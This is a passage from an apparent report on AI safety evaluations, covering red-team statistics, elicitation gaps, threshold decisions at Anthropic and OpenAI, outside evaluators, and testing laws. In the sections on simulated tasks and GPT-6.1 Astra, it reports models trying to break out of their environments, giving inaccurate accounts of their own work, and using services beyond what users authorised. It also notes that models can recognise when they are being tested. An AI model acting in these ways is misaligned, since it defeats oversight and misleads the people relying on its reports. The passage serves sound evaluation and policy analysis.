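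In one of Kaur's comparisons, with a 1% harm rate and 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits, as a single harmful reply. Both results favour the hypothesis that the model's harm rate is half that, because a model with the 1% rate would give about five harmful replies and one with half that rate would give two or three. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a clean record can outweigh a failure. For rarer harms, a single failure does count against the model, and it is much stronger evidence than a clean record.

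### Tests that tell safe models from unsafe ones

Developers can also test a model with skilled attackers who adapt to it, instead of a fixed list of prompts, and Kaur's calculation covers this case too. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign of attacks succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance against an acceptably safe one. If one campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

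Suppose an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much for a harm with a rate of one in 1,000. Now suppose a second campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5, and even five failures in a row would reduce them slightly less than one failure of the first campaign. Both teams would report a 90% success rate against unsafe models, but that figure is a poor guide to what a pass means because it leaves out how often the attack works on models that are safe enough.

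These percentages are illustrative, and the real ones are hard to obtain. To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a model they know is unsafe or has the ability in question. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The password-locked models described above could serve as controls for capability tests. Estimating q₀ is harder, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptably safe.

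The same reasoning applies to the laboratory tasks. If they are so difficult that a dangerous model would also solve only 30, a score of 30 is no evidence of safety. But if a model known to troubleshoot at expert level solves 78 with the same harness, a score of 30 is much stronger evidence of safety.

Testers can also learn more from each trial than whether it failed. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, estimate the probability that a given request will produce a harmful reply, even if that reply never appears. They then extrapolate from the riskiest requests in a small sample to the riskiest in a much larger one. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a different method, in which researchers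 alter a model to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered version and correct mathematically for the change.

The limits in the table assume that each trial yields only a yes or a no, so they apply only partly to these two methods. Both methods still depend on testing the right requests. A factor of ten is also a wide margin for a release decision, and Jones and colleagues warn that their forecasts can be sensitive to which requests are sampled.

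### When one trial resembles the next

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Test authors often write many questions from a few templates, so a model that gets one right tends to get similar ones right too. The usual correction divides the number of trials by the "design effect",

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ measures how strongly results within a group go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely.

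Suppose the 100 laboratory tasks consist of ten questions about each of ten experiments. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the 100 tasks carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. The interval around 30% widens to roughly 18% to 42%. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth only 18 independent tasks, and the upper end rises to about 51%, just above the threshold. The model's score hasn't changed, but the developer can no longer exclude luck. (These are approximations, since the exact interval requires a whole number of independent trials.)

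An adaptive attack is an extreme case. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has carried out one trial. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting the messages as a hundred trials.

The measured rate of harmful results also depends on whether each prompt or each reply counts as a trial. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful results for four of 328 prompts, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the company sampled five replies to each prompt, and Kaur points out that the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per reply, which is closer to what a user experiences.

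Testing each prompt once has a related weakness. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that models sometimes fail when researchers repeat a fixed prompt under fixed settings, and concludes that tests with one or a few samples underestimate the risk. This is right about individual prompts, because a model that fails on a prompt once in 50 replies will nearly always pass a single try. It is less clearly right about averages, because one reply to each of many different prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate.

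An average failure rate doesn't show whether the failures are spread over every prompt or concentrated on a few, and the same is true of averages over repeated attempts at capability tasks. Concentrated failures are much more dangerous once somebody finds one of those prompts and posts it online.

### The system customers receive

Testers examine a model with particular settings, tools and filters, often before the developer has finished adjusting them. One of the best studies of how much this matters is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had a newer model write the next reply. They used the results to predict how often the newer model would misbehave after release, then compared the predictions with what happened.

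The method was better than OpenAI's older tests at predicting which problems would become more or less common. For types of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts chosen because they had produced problems before. For GPT-5.4, however, its predictions of the rates themselves were only about as good overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, largely because many rates hardly changed.

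Williams and colleagues' least accurate prediction was for how often GPT-5.4 used the web browser as a calculator and misrepresented this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A developer that tests the same model it releases can therefore still be badly wrong about how the model will behave with customers if the test environment differs from the product.

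Developers who add filters after the test may make the released system safer than the tested one. If they add a browser or a longer memory, the system may become more capable, and the old score is no longer reliable.

### Changes after release

Even an unchanged model gets new users and new kinds of request. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when OpenAI moved to the next model. Some of the weekly variation may come from adjustments OpenAI made while a model was in use, such as giving it new instructions. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in one week before release is a rough guide to the following months.

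Simulation can also miss very rare events. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance of seeing it in a simulation of one million is about 10%. The chance may be lower still if the failure depends on a tool that earlier users didn't have.

A passed test doesn't certify the next model either. Developers sometimes test at intervals and assume that weaker abilities, called "precursor capabilities", will appear as a warning before the dangerous one does. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the dangerous ability may follow its precursor before the next test, or that a single advance in training may produce both at once. They conclude that evaluations can show the latest point at which a developer must act, but that waiting for them to reveal a problem may mean acting too late.

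### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. This is broader than the elicitation gap because it covers differences between testing and real-world use.

The two gaps can skew test results in opposite directions. Poor elicitation understates a model's ability, but much of the report's evidence concerns models that look more capable in tests than they are in real work. In one study, an AI agent wrote working code, but people had to put considerable effort into fixing its documentation and formatting before they could use it. Weak elicitation would offset the effect of tidy test conditions only by luck, and the two errors are less likely to cancel out for an attacker, who needs code that works and doesn't care about the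 documentation.

Benchmark scores can fail to reveal harmful behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

Part of the reason may be that tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The simulated conversations were much closer to the real ones, which favours tests built from ordinary use. But developers can learn little about determined attackers from such tests, because few ordinary users are trying to make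 a pathogen. Kaur found that the prompts in two public safety benchmarks were very unlike ordinary conversations, but rightly notes that they might still resemble real attacks. There is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

Evaluators differ over how much to rely on their results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the specific test settings. He also said there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, said that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models.

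These views are easier to reconcile when the claims are specific. A pass can be good evidence that a novice won't get expert laboratory help from one version of a model this spring, but almost no evidence that the model will be safe in every use next year. Developers could avoid much of the confusion by publishing the narrower claim with the score.

### A certificate for one model

A developer could do this with a short certificate stating what it tested, how it tested it, and what follows from the results. Kaur's template for reporting red-team results already covers many of these details, including the threat, the unit of trial, the exact counts, the positive control and the strongest claim that the result supports. The certificate should also record how much time the testers had. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with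 OpenAI's Astra before its release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, suggests that at least 20 are often necessary.

For the model that solved 30 laboratory tasks, with the missing details invented, the certificate might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 1.0, tested in a variant without refusals; filters switched off |
| Threat | A novice with public tools who wants to make a pathogen |
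| Tasks | 100 private troubleshooting tasks, ten on each of ten experiments; two virologists checked the answers |
| Harness | Web search, a calculator and saved notes; the best of six published harnesses in a trial run |
| Effort | Highest reasoning setting; 10 million tokens and one attempt per task; four testers for 20 business days |
| Scoring rule | Virologists mark each answer as solved or unsolved; the developer must report any cheating separately |
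| Positive control | A model known to troubleshoot at expert level solved 78 tasks |
| Result | 30 solved, against a threshold of 50; no refusals or detected cheating; 95% interval of about 18% to 42%, allowing for similar tasks |
| Date | 10 March 2027; lapses after six months, or sooner if the system changes or a better public harness appears |
| Claim supported | A novice using public tools is unlikely to get expert-level troubleshooting help from this version |
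| Claims not supported | Safety against states or people who retrain the model; safety when the model acts on its own; safety of later versions; anything about other harms |

A reader can challenge any line of this certificate. A virologist might object that novices would ask follow-up questions, or a security expert might object that 10 million tokens is too few. If somebody publishes a harness in April with which the model solves 55 tasks, the record of what happened in March is still accurate, but the certificate is no longer valid because the novice it describes now has better tools than the testers had.

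## What happened when tests could no longer rule out danger?

The imaginary model in that certificate passed with 20 tasks to spare. The strongest real models of 2025 and 2026 often had no such margin, because they scored near or above the threshold on tests that had become too easy. A developer can then add safeguards as if the model were dangerous, look for other evidence that it isn't, change what the threshold requires, or hold the model back. Anthropic and OpenAI between them did all four from May 2025 to September 2026.

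### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, as a precaution. Its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make biological or similar weapons. After the tests described earlier, Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 had this ability, but could not rule it out. The protections include filters against dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's parameters.

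OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Its Preparedness Framework counts a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but switched on the safeguards for that level as a precaution. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again because the company could not rule out that level of ability.

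Adding safeguards when a test is inconclusive is probably the best use of the result. The burden of the uncertainty falls on the developer, and if the model turns out to be harmless, the harm is limited to some unneeded engineering and some needlessly refused requests. But this settles the question for only one threshold. Every later model of similar strength starts above that threshold, so the question becomes whether it has reached the next one, where tests are harder to build and safeguards cost more.

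Most of this record comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because they published so much. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight companies disclosed about their 2025 models. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, but judged that it had not reached the critical level. Meta mentioned expert-designed weapons tests for Llama 4 without giving the methods. The institute found no mention of biological, chemical or hacking tests for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

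### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of sixteen

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model reaches it by being able to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. The fear was that such a model could speed up AI development until safety work no longer kept pace. The decision had already been "non-trivial" for the previous model, according to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that most of its automated tests no longer helped:

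| Automated test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level machine-learning code | 100 times faster | 190 times (standard harness); 427 times (experimental harness) |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Small research projects like those of Anthropic's staff | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex cases | 90% | 65.8% |
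| Repairing real software, 45 hardest problems | 22.5 solved | 21.2 solved |

The first row shows an elicitation gap, since a new harness more than doubled the best result. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve even a 300-fold speed-up.

Opus 4.6 still fell short on the last two tests, the second of which belongs to a lower threshold. A developer eager to release could have relied on these results, but Anthropic wisely did not. The repair problems come from SWE-bench Verified, whose faulty checks may account for part of the shortfall.

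Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether it was more than 50% likely that three months of better harnesses and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reports that each of them either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and it gives the final count of yes answers as zero out of 16.

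The median staff respondent also estimated that the model had doubled their productivity, with answers ranging from a 30% gain to 700%. Some thought it had enough "raw power" for an entry-level job. But staff reported that it struggled to manage a week's work with the usual ambiguities, missed simple solutions, revised its plans badly after getting new information, and lost track of large bodies of code. Anthropic's records of internal use also showed the model failing a significant number of real tasks that a junior researcher would have found straightforward.

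Anthropic had a reasonable argument for asking its staff, because they had watched the model attempt a researcher's actual job, which a fixed set of tasks can only imitate. The company also included people from general research and maintenance roles, because enthusiasts tend to work on whatever is easiest to automate.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold but in a "gray zone", and said the case for this was more tenuous than for any earlier model. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written argument that the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own was acceptable. Anthropic wrote that document anyway and published it within days of the launch. A different survey result would therefore have changed little about the release, which somewhat weakens the criticism that followed.

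thezvi thought the release was right but that the process behind it was "breaking down", and reacted to the reliance on a staff survey with "Yikes", while adding that every other company's system was worse. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on LessWrong, credits Anthropic with being open about the problem but objects that it offered no remedy. In July, thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, still saw no sign of one.

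### METR's objections to the survey

The most detailed criticism came from METR, an outside reviewer Anthropic had invited. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined the survey questions, which Anthropic had shared privately. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen that option and the result would have looked unanimous, yet Anthropic was using the survey to support a claim that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any number.

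The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and the opening line said that staff's answers would be a main input to the decision. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more danger. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly said that the model was below the threshold, so the accurate count was 15 out of 16, with one unclear.

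Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if 16 randomly chosen staff all agreed, about 17% of the staff could still disagree, and agreement among colleagues wouldn't make them right. METR doubts that people judge AI's effect on their own work well. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. People who overrate AI and still say it can't replace a junior colleague are probably correct, so that error would make the survey more reassuring. But the programmers were estimating the effect on work they had just done, while Anthropic's staff had to guess what a new model could do with tools that nobody had built.

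METR's other main objection was to the threshold, because ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dramatic acceleration in progress. Progress might accelerate that much if a model ran every experiment while people chose the research direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own measurements and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. Public use provides good evidence, but no developer can have it before a release.

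### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

Hacking tests had also become too easy. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench and saturated every other cyber test Anthropic used. Anthropic's policy set no threshold for hacking, so these results triggered no requirement, though the company strengthened its misuse detection. OpenAI did have hacking thresholds, and its GPT-6 Astra reached the level above High.

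Under OpenAI's policy, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and paused parts of the work. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

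OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how, over the next few weeks, testers went from being unable to rule out dangerous capabilities to finding them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, so the test could not measure any greater ability. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen the material in training. Its staff built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In sessions with experts, it then broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary account to full control.

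These successes aren't open to the doubts that surround a low score. One working attack demonstrated a dangerous capability that a perfect benchmark score could not establish. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems and the company's published examples cover one browser and one operating system. It decided to treat the model as meeting the definition.

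A Critical finding did not stop the release. OpenAI announced the finding on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations, Axios reported. Only a small group of testers had access to its strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. A different kind of test justified the release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tasks that offered a chance to break into the surrounding systems, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

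The capability finding is the strongest evidence in this case. The safeguard results are much weaker, even though the argument for release depends on them once a developer concedes that a model is dangerous. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, about one attempt in twelve gets through, and the filters and monitoring have to catch it. The clean record in the simulated tasks is a big improvement on Sol's, but the doubts described earlier about rare failures and models that recognise a test still apply.

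### One biological threshold reached, the next not

By September 2026, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can help people make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the extremely specialised experts a well-resourced team would need to make new ones. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and gives it the same expanded biological safeguards as the earlier Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

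Anthropic based the second half of that finding on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biology tests, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. In July, Anthropic had similarly cleared Claude Opus 5 of CB-2 by judging it no riskier than Mythos 5. The conclusion for Mythos 5 was itself "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to Anthropic's card (copied in *Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

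Comparing each new model with its predecessor is a sensible way to save effort, but small gains can add up unnoticed. Suppose a company clears a model that solves 40 of the 100 laboratory tasks, then clears each successor because it solves only four more than the last. The third successor solves 52, which is over the threshold of 50. Anthropic had warned of this "frog-boiling effect" in the Opus 4.6 card, and for that reason gave little weight to one of its biology tests. The best protection is to check each model against the fixed list of weaknesses as well as against its predecessor, which Anthropic did at least partly for Opus 5.5.

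The quality of the original finding then matters a great deal. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, agrees that Mythos 5.1 had probably not reached CB-2, but considers the evidence thin. The finding depended mostly on sessions with experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them assessed help with chemical weapons. In one automated task, designing RNA sequences, the model had a budget of a million tokens, worth about $50. The critique estimates that the people the model was compared with had two to ten times the resources, and recommends showing how the score changes with a larger budget. It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks, although the company had given outsiders an early version to test for other dangers.

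### What experts and uplift trials can add

Expert red teams can follow up on a surprising answer, unlike a fixed test. More than a dozen specialists examined Opus 4.6 for Anthropic, covering the path from designing a biological agent to spreading it. They found the model fast and wide-ranging but overconfident. It invented citations and judged poorly which ideas were worth pursuing. These findings are more informative than a score because they show which part of a real project would go wrong. However, the exercise is hard to repeat, a different group might have asked better questions, and there is no way to calculate a confidence interval for the experts' opinions.

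Uplift studies come closest to measuring what the thresholds describe, the help a person gets from a model. In one trial of Opus 4.6, 20 biologists with doctorates spent up to 20 hours designing new laboratory work, some with the model and others with only the internet. Those with the model scored about twice as high, but graders judged no plan both highly creative and likely to work. In another trial, experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. The average was 6.6 errors with Opus 4.6, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 8.4 with the older Opus 4. The groups had three, four and two days respectively, and those with more time made fewer errors, so time could explain the differences, including why Opus 4.6 was apparently less helpful than Opus 4.5.

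Anthropic had also changed the threshold for that virus trial. Previously, fewer than 4.5 errors would have counted as an important warning. After consulting experts, the company lowered the figure to 1.8, which it said better reflected how hard it is to follow complex instructions in a real laboratory. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, which was above both figures, but a future model that made between 1.8 and 4.5 errors would no longer trigger the warning. A company that changes a threshold like this while testing a product should expect questions about its reasons.

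The largest test of novices took place in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models or the internet alone, on tasks that together resemble the steps of rebuilding a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

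Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −9 to +6, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the completion rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial shows that AI models in mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it leaves open whether they gave a modest minority useful help.

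The trial is still valuable evidence against reading too much into benchmarks. Opus 4.6, a later model, scored 48% on a virology test on which experts average 22%, and someone who saw only that score would hardly guess how little its predecessors had helped novices in the lab. But the results came out in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in the meantime. No developer will hold a model for half a year to wait for such a study, so developers can use a trial like this to check past decisions and correct conclusions drawn from benchmarks, but not to decide whether to release the model it tests.

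### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and later that month replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained these thresholds. According to *Section 2*, a summary of a later system card, the new version puts less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models, and if a new model is significantly more capable, the company must discuss how that affects the last report.

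Anthropic's old policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's first stated reason was that its tests had become inconclusive. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies had produced ambiguous results, and better models were out by the time the studies finished. Anthropic also argued that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't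 help anyone.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told the magazine that he liked the emphasis on publishing risk reports. But he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm. He also took the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

Anthropic was right that a yes-or-no rule is hard to apply when tests can't settle the answer, and the Opus 4.6 survey shows how strained its attempts to do so had become. Its new policy is harder to defend. Growing doubt used to push the company towards stronger safeguards and eventually a pause, but now it leads to a longer explanation, and competition can excuse the company from stopping. Anthropic removed the firmest part of its commitment in the same month that it predicted, "with high probability", that models in the near future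 could cross its research threshold.

The thresholds have kept changing. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for novel weapons. In September, Anthropic cleared Opus 5.5 on research automation because the model was far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and because internal measures showed no sustained AI-driven doubling of the pace of development. Measuring the pace addresses METR's complaint that progress could accelerate without full automation. But replacing research scientists sounds like a higher bar than replacing an entry-level researcher, so differences between the February and September results may reflect changes in the thresholds as well as in the models.

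### The release that tests stopped

Tests did stop one major release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it at the end of September, according to a report in *The Wall Street Journal* recounted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. The model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

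Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone than its predecessor to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. The same persistence may have led it to use outside services without permission, even when that could be unsafe. Jain said the two were difficult to balance. OpenAI gave up a more capable product just before its annual developer conference, which is good evidence that a test result can outweigh commercial pressure.

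It helped that these propensity evaluations found misbehavior, because OpenAI then didn't have to prove that anything was absent. The testers also had a baseline from the previous version a few weeks earlier. If GPT-6.1 Astra had behaved perfectly, OpenAI would have faced the usual problem of deciding how much to trust a clean result.

The decision was also voluntary and applied only to this version. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will build later GPT-6 models on the same base and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. If that training resembles the tests the model failed, a better score on those tests will be weaker evidence of good behaviour in general, because the new model may have learned to behave well mainly in similar situations. OpenAI would need new tests to check how it behaves in other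 situations.

### Ten business days

Outside evaluators could supply such tests, but they have little time and limited access to the models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some evaluators say they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection that caps how much they can use the model, which rules out large or thorough evaluations. These limits widen the elicitation gap because testers have little room for long runs or repeated attempts.

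METR (2026) had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 and ran five tasks. That is more than the four days SecureBio had with Astra, but half of the 20 days that the voluntary standard AEF-1 describes as often necessary. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week with Opus 4.6. Anthropic correctly says in its Opus 5.5 card that external testing was consistent with its finding on AI research, but METR says it did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

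Developers are also short of time. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results "under time pressure". Anthropic did not think this posed a significant risk, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had coherent, dangerous goals of its own. But it acknowledged that teams in a hurry may accept changes they don't fully understand. According to the change log in its system card, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results on 22 September, nearly three weeks after the release, because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. OpenAI (2026) also records updates to its alignment tests that day. The HealthBench mistake probably did little harm because the benchmark tests medical conversations, but a similar mistake in a weapons test could have affected the release.

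The cost of testing is a growing obstacle. AISI reported that its long hacking attempts cost $10 per run, so making 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $100,000 for a single model. For harder tests, evaluators must also pay for the material. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished flaws. He would have to buy them on the exploit market, where each costs $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Twenty flaws, the number in OpenAI's V8 test, would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose its value once somebody published or repaired it.

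Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that the short deadlines and poor access arise because companies let evaluators in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." METR's work with Anthropic shows that companies have this power even when relations are good. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for Opus 5.5, though METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's critical review of the February Risk Report, but let it appear without redactions. It had allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never come out.

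## When is a legal duty to test met in name only?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by choice, and Anthropic rewrote its own policy when the old one became hard to apply. A legal duty is supposed to bind a company even when it would rather not comply. Whether it does depends on the wording, who checks, and what happens after a bad result. If a developer does everything the text requires, but the result would have been much the same whether or not the model was dangerous, it has met the duty to test in name only.

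### What the laws and agreements require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act is the most demanding text in force. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the market. Providers must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate the risks. The article does not mention harnesses, computing budgets or refusals.

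Those details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the Code, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, however, and a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the obligations took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not demand access to a model, order a recall or otherwise enforce them until 2 August 2026.

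In an appendix on elicitation, the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating a model's abilities and to guard against sandbagging. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation skills of potential misusers and test the model with tools like those it will have in use. Outside evaluators must normally take part. Signatories may release the model only if they find the risk acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after testing.

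*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lets developers decide what their duty to test involves. It applies mainly to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they approach capability thresholds, safeguards and outside assessments. By the time they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. The law does not specify which tests to run, which harness to use or how much effort to put in. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not.

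This gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that promises 20 business days of testing with the best public harness breaks the law if it stops after ten days, but probably wouldn't if it had promised only "appropriate testing".

New York began with a much stricter text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to describe in detail how they tested whether somebody could increase the risk by modifying the model, running it with more computing power or combining it with other software. This requirement roughly describes the elicitation gap. Developers would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them.

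New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which she signed in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment (New York State Assembly, 2026) replaced the original text with one close to California's law, and its transparency requirements include none of these provisions. It differs slightly from California's law in requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the maximum penalties fell by 90%. California's law also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, SB 315, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

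At the federal level, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed a framework in August 2026 for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, but participation is voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that has no legal force. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

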